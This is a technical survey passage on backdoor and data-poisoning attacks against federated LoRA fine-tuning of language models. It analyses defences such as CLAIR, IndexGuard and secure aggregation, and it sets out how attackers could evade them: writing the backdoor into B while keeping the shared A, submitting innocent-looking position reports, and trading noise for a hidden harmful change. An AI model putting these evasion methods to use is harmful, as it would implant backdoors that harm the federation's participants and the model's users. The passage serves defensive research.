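The server can compare two 4096 by 4096 products using the identity given earlier for adapters of unequal rank, which turns their inner product into $\mathrm{tr}[(B_i^\top B_j)(A_jA_i^\top)]$. At rank 16, this takes about 2 million multiplications, as many as the norm of a single product. Writing out both products and comparing them entry by entry would take about 554 million, or 264 times as many.

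Inner products are enough to compute distances, since

$$\|B_iA_i-B_jA_j\|_F^2=\|B_iA_i\|_F^2+\|B_jA_j\|_F^2-2\langle B_iA_i,B_jA_j\rangle.$$

Norm limits, cosine similarity, Krum, FoolsGold and spectral signatures can be computed without the individual entries of an update, but the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean need them. Kurtosis, the strongest single measure on Llama, needs them too, though the server could estimate it from a random sample of entries.

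With ten clients, the server can compare their changes instead of their whole adapters by treating the broadcast adapter as an eleventh upload. This takes 66 inner products per weight matrix, or 138 million multiplications. LLaMA-7B has 128 attention matrices of this size, so the total is 17.7 billion. The model needs nearly 7 billion multiplications to process one token, so checking all ten clients takes about as much computation as running the model on three tokens. Late in training, the changes are small compared with the adapter, so the server should compute the inner products at high precision to keep rounding errors from obscuring the changes.

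Cost is therefore not a good reason to skip the check. A better objection is that under separate averaging, the clients' own products are not what the server applies. The same identity offers a way around this. The server can compute the product of the averages with and without client $m$ and measure the difference,

$$\|\bar B\bar A-\bar B_{-m}\bar A_{-m}\|_F,$$

where $\bar B_{-m}$ and $\bar A_{-m}$ are the averages over the other clients. In the earlier example with nine honest uploads of $(1,1)$, leaving out the tenth client always gives a result of 1.00. The upload $(10,0)$ changes the result by 0.71, $(10,0.1)$ by 0.73 and $(-1,-1)$ by 0.36, while another honest upload changes it by nothing.

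This is again arithmetic and has not been tested as a defence. Honest clients that factor their updates differently would also cause a change, and several attackers could each stay below the limit.

### CLAIR and the shared row space

He, Chen and Feng (2026) propose CLAIR, a detector with a mathematical guarantee, in *Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment*. CLAIR assumes that honest clients' A matrices have the same row space, so they respond to the same $r$ input directions, while their B matrices map those directions to different outputs. He and colleagues call any client that does not fit this pattern contaminated, whether it is malicious or just unusual.

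If $W_i=W_0+B_iA$ is an honest client's adapted weight matrix, the difference between two honest clients is

$$W_i-W_j=(B_i-B_j)A.$$

The pretrained weights cancel, so the server doesn't need to know them, and every row of the difference lies in the shared row space. CLAIR uses this as follows:

1. The server computes the difference for every pair of clients and stacks these blocks into one tall matrix $D$.
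2. It splits $D$ into $L+S$ plus a small error. A penalty on the singular values of $L$ keeps its rank low, and a penalty on the norm of each block of $S$ makes most blocks exactly zero. $L$ should capture the structure that honest clients share, and $S$ the pairs that include a contaminated client.
3. It takes the row space of $L$ as its estimate of the shared one and removes the part of every difference that lies in it.
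4. It keeps a client if what remains is small in its comparisons with at least half of the other clients.

The split into $L$ and $S$ is not unique, because part of a contaminated block can lie in the shared row space and so fit into either matrix. He et al. prove that the row space is still recoverable. Without noise, every optimal solution recovers it exactly. With noise, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ for $K$ clients, and the probability of keeping exactly the honest clients approaches one as $K$ grows.

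The proof relies on several assumptions:

- More than half of the clients are honest.
- The honest A matrices have nearly the same row space, and the honest B matrices differ enough to reveal all of it.
- No single pair of clients dominates the shared structure.
- The difference between any contaminated client and any honest one lies at least partly outside the shared row space.

The proof also requires contaminated pairs to be rare, which is much stricter than requiring an honest majority. Its condition is $\sqrt{\mu rs/G}<ab/(1+a)^2$, where $s$ of the $G$ pairs are contaminated, $\mu$ is at least 1, and $a$ and $b$ lie between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is always below 1/4, so the contaminated share $s/G$ must be below $1/(16r)$. One contaminated client among $K$ contaminates $2/K$ of the pairs. With one such client, the guarantee can therefore hold only if there are at least 97 clients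 at rank $r=3$, or at least 513 at rank 16.

In experiments, CLAIR worked well beyond these limits. The experiments simulated linear regressions with rank-2 adapters and contaminated 40% of the clients with random, unstructured changes. For 20 by 20 matrices, CLAIR classified every client correctly. For 50 by 50 matrices, it missed 20 to 25% of the contaminated clients, but the reported accuracies imply that it never excluded an honest one.

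In a small test on transformers, He and colleagues used rank-3 adapters to train a model with two attention blocks to copy repeated letter sequences. Nine clients had suitable data and one had learned a mismatched copying task. CLAIR identified that client whether the honest clients' tasks were the same or varied. When the tasks were the same, averaging all ten clients reduced accuracy to 62.9%, compared with 78.3% for clients that trained alone and 78.5% with CLAIR. When they varied, CLAIR beat training alone by about 0.1 percentage points.

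The detection threshold was 0.5 for identical tasks and 0.01 for varied ones. A server that doesn't know how similar its clients are would have trouble choosing between thresholds that differ by a factor of 50. The mismatched client also did not try to avoid detection.

An attacker who knows about CLAIR can hide by keeping the shared A and writing the backdoor into B. Every difference between the attacker's weights and an honest client's then lies in the shared row space, and step 3 removes it. Returning the broadcast A unchanged also defeats Horus. Under FFA-LoRA, all clients keep the same A, so CLAIR can't distinguish any of them. CLAIR is best suited to detecting attackers who change the input directions, for example by aligning a row of A with a rare trigger.

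### Poison spread over honest clients

Horus and CLAIR both compare clients with one another, so they rely on honest clients being free of the attack. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, study a case where honest clients carry the attack. An attacker publishes poisoned examples on public platforms, honest clients include them in their training data, and every client follows the protocol correctly.

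Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B on question answering, with ten clients and rank-4 adapters. The trigger was either the ordinary word "Firstly" or one of a few rare tokens. When 10% of the training data contained the backdoor, spread across all clients, the attack success rate was between 93% and nearly 100%. Poisoning 2% was enough for a success rate above 70%.

Spreading the poison across more clients seems to help the attacker even without adding more of it. In another test, the poisoning rate stayed at 10% while the number of affected clients varied. The attack succeeded less than 1% of the time with one affected client and more than 60% of the time with four. If the 10% refers to each affected client's data, as the paper's wording suggests, then 4% of all the clients' data was poisoned when four were affected. Poisoning 2% of the data, spread over all ten clients,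 worked at least about as well.

The algebra of separate averaging supports the same conclusion. If all ten clients learn the same backdoor and encode it in similar factors, the cross terms also reproduce it, so it reaches the global model at full strength.

Robust aggregation still worked when fewer than half of the clients were affected. Krum and FreqFed, a filter that analyses the frequency components of updates, kept the backdoor's success rate near zero and reduced ordinary accuracy by only 1 to 2 points on average. Both failed once most clients were affected. Krum selects a typical upload, which in that case contains the backdoor. The abstract's claim that existing defences are fundamentally ineffective is therefore too strong, but it holds when most clients' data is poisoned.

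Zhao and colleagues measured how strongly the global update moved in the direction that separates affected from clean clients. This signal rose quickly, then faded, because a model that has already learned the backdoor gets almost no further gradient from the poisoned examples. A server that starts checking late may therefore find affected and clean uploads almost indistinguishable, even though the backdoor is fully active.

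A detector calibrated on labelled adapters compares each upload with known examples instead of with the other clients' uploads, so it doesn't need most clients to be clean. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues built one that recognised adapters trained on as little as 1% poisoned data, so it might flag all ten clients in this situation. Rejecting all of them would end the training, and the server would still not know which examples to remove. However, the server could apply such a detector directly to the global adapter, without access to individual uploads.

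## Detection when the server sees only sums

The detectors described so far inspect each client's upload, and an upload can reveal private data. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a phone keyboard model with one parameter per word of its vocabulary. The nonzero entries of a client's update show which words the user has typed. Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the uploads, so the server can tell that somebody typed a word but not who. For the same reason, it can't tell which client planted a backdoor.

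### Masks that cancel

Suppose three clients hold the numbers 12, 7 and 30, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. Each pair agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its own number and the other subtracts from its own. Clients 1 and 2 agree on 41, clients 1 and 3 on 88, and clients 2 and 3 on 15.

- Client 1 sends 12 + 41 + 88 = 141, which becomes 41.
- Client 2 sends 7 − 41 + 15 = −19, which becomes 81.
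- Client 3 sends 30 − 88 − 15 = −73, which becomes 27.

The server adds the masked uploads 41, 81 and 27 and gets 149, which is 49 modulo 100, the sum of the clients' values 12, 7 and 30. Any single upload looks random, since 41 could stand for any value from 0 to 99. Real clients round the entries of their updates to integers and mask each entry in this way.

If a client drops out, its masks no longer cancel, so the other clients hold shares of its secrets that the server can use to rebuild the masks. Each client also adds a second, private mask, because the server could otherwise pretend that a client had dropped out and unmask its upload. A later paper, *LightSecAgg* (2021), calls rebuilding masks a major bottleneck with many users and proposes a protocol to address it.

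Bonawitz and colleagues consider servers that spy on users or lie to them, but assume that all users follow the protocol. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that a malicious client can mask any numbers it likes. Such a client can also inflate the number of training examples it reports, because the server needs only the total across clients.

A server that sees only the sum of the clients' uploads can't distinguish nine clients that send 1 and one that sends 10 from ten clients that each send 1.9, because both sums are 19. Norm limits on individual uploads, Krum, FoolsGold and detectors that inspect the LoRA factors all need each client's upload, so the server can't use them. It can still test the global adapter and may notice that something is wrong, but it won't know which client to exclude.

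### What each design needs

Secure aggregation works with a design if the server can compute the global update from a sum. The table shows how many numbers one client has to mask for a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix at rank 16, calculated from the algebra of each design.

| Design | What the server needs | Numbers to mask |
|---|---|---|
| Separate averaging | Sum of the $B$ matrices and sum of the $A$ matrices | 131,072 |
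| $A$ frozen | Sum of the $B$ matrices | 65,536 |
| Only $A$ shared | Sum of the $A$ matrices | 65,536 |
| Stacking | Every client's $B$ and $A$ | Masking does not work |
| Product averaging | Sum of the products, or every client's $B$ and $A$ | 16,777,216 for the products |

FedIT works unchanged, but the server can no longer limit each client's factors, so it loses its protection against uploads such as $(10,0.1)$. FFA-LoRA still gives the exact average of the products, but the server can check only the total it applies, not each client's contribution.

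Stacking fails when the server sees only sums, because adding the clients' factors destroys the separate blocks. Each client could put its block in its own position in an otherwise empty stack and mask the whole stack, but the sum would be the complete stack, and the server could read every block. SDFLoRA, the stacking design of Shen and colleagues, protects the uploads with noise instead. Each client keeps one adapter private and shares only a second adapter, after adding noise to it.

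To average the products, FlexLoRA's server collects every client's $B$ and $A$. Clients could multiply their factors themselves and mask the dense result, but for LLaMA-7B's 128 attention matrices, each client would have to send 2.1 billion numbers per round, about a third of the model's parameter count. FedEx-LoRA has the same problem because its residual contains the sum of the products.

The randomised decomposition mentioned earlier could be used to reduce the amount of data clients mask, though the following protocol is derived and untested. Each client masks $B_i(A_i\Omega)$, where $\Omega$ is a random 4096 by 32 matrix shared by all clients. The server sums these, computes an orthonormal basis $Q$ for the columns of the sum and broadcasts $Q$. Each client then masks $(Q^\top B_i)A_i$, and the server uses the sum of these to compute an approximate truncated product. Each client masks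 262,144 numbers in total, 64 times fewer than in the dense version. The approximation is good only if the weaker directions of the aggregate are small.

Masking can still work when clients use different ranks. In *Federated Sketching LoRA* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2025), clients train selected slots of one global adapter, so all updates have the same shape once zeros fill the other slots. RBLA could work similarly if the server knows the ranks. But if only one client has a slot, the sum for that slot is that client's upload, so a high-rank client loses its privacy in the slots where it has the most influence. *SHE-LoRA* (2025) handles unequal ranks with homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but leaves poisoning and backdoors to other defences.

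### Sums over small groups

Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues (2023), in *FedGT*, call the trade-off between privacy and security fundamental and propose a compromise in which the server sees sums over overlapping groups of clients. With five clients, one group might contain clients 1, 2 and 4, and a second group might contain clients 2, 3 and 5. If a test flags only the first group, the suspects are clients 1 and 4, because client 2 also belongs to the clean group. Any combination of the two sums involves at least three clients, so each client has the same privacy as under secure aggregation among three.

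In one set of experiments, 15 clients formed eight overlapping groups of four, which gave each client the same privacy as secure aggregation among four clients. The server tested each group's model on a small validation set and identified most of the clients that had flipped labels in image data. The method needs some groups without an attacker, because otherwise it flags everyone. The experiments tested the groups in only one round, so an attacker that behaved honestly until after that round would have escaped detection. The server could repeat the tests, but this would add overhead.

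For LoRA, group sums would make an attacker easier to detect. When the server averages the two LoRA matrices separately, the product of the attacker's own matrices has a weight of 1/16 in a group of four, compared with 1/225 among all 15 clients. However, a validation set that reveals flipped labels can still miss a backdoor if it doesn't contain the trigger.

### How quickly a shared backdoor spreads

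*INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, ICML 2026) studies LoRA directly and first measures what happens without a defence. Two of ten clients inserted a fixed trigger sentence into 5% of their examples, or about 1% of all the data if the clients held equal amounts. The attack success rate approached 100% within 30 rounds, both for BERT on film reviews and for Llama-2-7B on news topics. Ordinary accuracy stayed largely stable, so routine tests would not have revealed the attack.

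In another test, three of ten clients poisoned 10% of their data. When all three used the same trigger, the attack success rate was 16.7% after the first round, 82.9% by the fifth and almost 99% by the ninth. When each used a different trigger, the average success rate was only 33.4% by round 10. This may be largely because only one client, instead of three, trained each backdoor.

The paper's algorithm averages changes in the factors. If these tests also used it, they show that separate averaging does not stop a persistent backdoor, even though it gives a single attacker's product a low weight.

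### IndexGuard

IndexGuard lets the server see the positions of each client's largest changes, but not their values. A round works as follows:

1. Each client trains the broadcast adapter and computes how much every entry of $A$ and $B$ has changed in the attention layers' query and value matrices.
2. It sends the server the positions of the $K$ largest changes, ignoring their signs.
3. The server computes the overlap of every pair of clients, $|S_i\cap S_j|/K$, where $S_i$ is client $i$'s set of positions.
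4. It clusters the clients by overlap, usually into two groups, and treats the largest group as honest. It excludes a smaller group if that group's members overlap unusually strongly with one another.
5. The remaining clients send their actual changes through secure aggregation.

IndexGuard assumes that clients with the same backdoor change more of the same entries than honest clients with different data do. In the standard test, 6 of 30 clients were malicious and poisoned 5% of their data. IndexGuard classified between 98.2% and 100% of clients correctly, with AUCs of at least 0.982, across film reviews, news topics and two sets of harmful instructions. A server that flagged nobody would have classified 80% of clients correctly. IndexGuard performed about as well as PEFTGuard, a detector that is trained on labelled adapters and needs to read the weights.

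Detection accuracy fell slightly with more clients, from 98.2% with 25 to 95.4% with 100 for rare-word triggers. When attackers used different triggers, a modified rule that also flags groups unlike the majority reached 90% to 100%. Filtering kept attack success low over 30 rounds, but the model's ordinary accuracy dropped from 92.1% to 89.5% on film reviews and from 69.0% to 65.1% on news topics, partly because the server also lost the malicious clients' clean data. The extra step added less than 0.3% to the time per round.

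One published example doesn't fit the rule as written. Dogani and colleagues report the overlaps for 30 clients, nine of them attackers. The attackers overlap by 0.33 on average, the honest clients by 0.29, and clients from different groups by about 0.24, so the groups are visibly distinct. But the rule excludes a smaller group only if its average overlap exceeds the median of the groups' averages by 0.05. With two groups, the median is the midpoint, so the attackers would need a lead of 0.10, and theirs is less than 0.05. The experiments may have used a different rule or setting from the one in the paper.

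The method also assumes that most clients are honest, that all adapters have the same layout and, in its basic form, that the attackers share a trigger. It cannot flag a lone attacker because the rule considers only groups of at least two, which is a serious gap in a federation of ten institutions. The positions of an update's largest entries also do not reveal its size, because multiplying the update by ten leaves those positions unchanged and secure aggregation hides the enlarged values. Dogani and colleagues count this insensitivity to scale as an advantage, since honest clients' updates may differ in scale, but the server then needs another way to enforce a norm limit.

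### Whether positions mean the same thing

Different pairs of factors $B$ and $A$ can have the same product $BA$, so a client can change every entry in its report without changing the product. Even swapping two of the adapter's slots moves their largest entries to different columns of $B$ and rows of $A$.

Dogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem and respond by comparing the adapter entries that the protocol distributes. All clients start each round from the same factors, number the entries in the same order and measure changes from that starting point. The entries therefore probably stay matched among honest clients, at least when training is short, and the detection results suggest that they match well enough in practice.

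This does not constrain an attacker. Under separate averaging, refactoring may weaken the attacker's backdoor through the cross terms, because its factors no longer fit those of the other clients. Product averaging removes that drawback, so several attackers could each refactor their adapters differently, contribute the same backdoor and report positions with little overlap. FFA-LoRA suits IndexGuard better, since an honest client can't refactor its update and positions in $B$ keep their meaning. In FLoRA, positions in $B$ would have different meanings from the start if clients drew their own random $A$.

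### Clients that misreport

Attackers can also lie about their positions. Dogani and colleagues tested clients that trained on poisoned data but mixed honest-looking positions into their reports.

| Share of differing positions taken from the poisoned update | Attack success after ten rounds, without filtering | AUC | Clients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55.1% | 0.55 | 71.2% |
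| 0.2 | 58.3% | 0.66 | 75.8% |
| 0.3 | 62.6% | 0.69 | 77.7% |
| 0.4 | 66.5% | 0.94 | 96.7% |
| 0.5 | 82.4% | 1.00 | 100% |

At a share of 0.1, detection was close to chance. If six of the 30 clients were malicious, as in the standard test, flagging no clients would have been more accurate than using the detector.

A client sends its report before its masked update, and the server can't check whether the two match. An attacker should therefore be able to submit the most innocent-looking report together with its full-strength update. Dogani and colleagues interpret the table as a trade-off between a strong backdoor and an innocent-looking report, but the protocol doesn't force an attacker to choose. The attack success figures would make sense if the attackers had also restricted their updates to fit their reports, but the paper doesn't say so.

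Their proposed remedy is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a client prove that it computed the positions correctly without revealing the values. The prototype takes about four seconds to produce a proof for 32 numbers, while a rank-8 adapter on the query and value matrices of Llama-2-7B has about 4.2 million. The proof covers a model the client has committed to, but the description includes no check that the client later masks that same model. Even a complete proof would not show that the training data were clean.

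Positions can also leak private information, as the keyboard example shows, although entries of an attention adapter correspond less directly to words. Clients can hide the positions with a keyed hash, which preserves the overlaps. But all clients share the key, so a server that colludes with one of them can recover everyone's positions.

### Noise on one factor or two

Differential privacy limits what an upload reveals about any one training example. The usual method clips each example's gradient and adds Gaussian noise. If a client adds noise $\xi_B$ and $\xi_A$ to its two factors, the product becomes

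$$(B+\xi_B)(A+\xi_A)=BA+\xi_BA+B\xi_A+\xi_B\xi_A.$$

The last term grows with the square of the noise level $\sigma$. Sun and colleagues therefore argue for freezing $A$, which leaves only the noise term $\xi_BA_0$. On a 1024 by 1024 matrix at rank 8, they found that LoRA produced about three times as much noise as full fine-tuning at $\sigma=0.99$, which corresponds to a privacy level of $\epsilon=6$ in their example. This is consistent with the algebra, since $\xi_B\xi_A$ is typically $\sigma\sqrt r=2.8$ times as large as the noise in full fine-tuning.

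If ten clients add independent noise to both factors, separate averaging divides the size of the $\xi_B\xi_A$ term by ten, while product averaging and stacking divide it by only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2. By this derivation, separate averaging has a small advantage over these two exact methods.

A system can also avoid the extra term without permanently freezing $A$, by choosing for each layer and round which factor to train. *Adaptive Selection of LoRA Components in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach and reports gains of up to 7.5 percentage points on language-understanding tasks. But the choice depends on scores averaged over the clients, so a malicious client could send false scores to influence which factor everyone trains.

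### Noise and backdoors

Noise can help hide an attack. If each of the 65,536 entries in a rank-16 $B$ has noise of size $\sigma$, the noise has a norm of about $256\sigma$. An attacker can add a harmful change of norm $50\sigma$, reduce its own noise to $251\sigma$ and end up with the same total norm as an honest client. A server that knew the direction of the harmful change would detect it immediately, because honest noise has a size of only about $\sigma$ in any single direction, but the server usually doesn't know that direction.

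Rewarding clients for adding little noise could give an attacker more influence. *WinFLoRA* (Kou, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) estimates each client's noise from the part of its adapter that lies outside the directions shared by the others, then weights clients by the inverse of that estimate. Suppose nine honest clients add noise of size $\sigma$, and an attacker adds none but submits a harmful change of norm $50\sigma$ that lies outside the shared directions. The attacker's estimated noise is about $0.2\sigma$, so it gets 36% of the total weight instead of the 10% it would get under equal weighting. The server must read every client's adapter to estimate the noise, so WinFLoRA is incompatible with secure aggregation.

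Noise may also disturb IndexGuard's positions. Dogani and colleagues bound the probability that noise changes a client's reported set by $2M\exp(-\Delta^2/8\sigma^2)$, where $M$ is the number of entries and $\Delta$ is the gap between the smallest reported change and the largest unreported one. For 4.2 million entries, keeping this bound below 1% requires a gap of about $13\sigma$. Neighbouring values in a list this long will usually be much closer together, so the bound gives little assurance. The method may still work, because it needs only a difference in overlap between groups, not identical sets.

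Whether noise weakens a backdoor depends partly on whether the malicious client follows the training procedure. If it does, clipping limits the influence of each poisoned example, but a client that writes its own factors can skip both the clipping and the noise. The formal differential privacy guarantee is also weak protection against backdoors. At $\epsilon=6$, it allows a single example to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to $e^6$, or about 400, and the bound is looser for many poisoned examples.

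If an attacker pushes in the same direction for 100 rounds and honest training doesn't correct it, its total contribution grows to 100 times that of a single round, while independent noise grows only tenfold. Sun et al., Kim et al. and Kou et al. measure accuracy without backdoor attackers, and Dogani et al. include backdoors but don't vary the noise. None of their experiments therefore shows how much privacy noise would reduce attack success under any of these aggregation designs.
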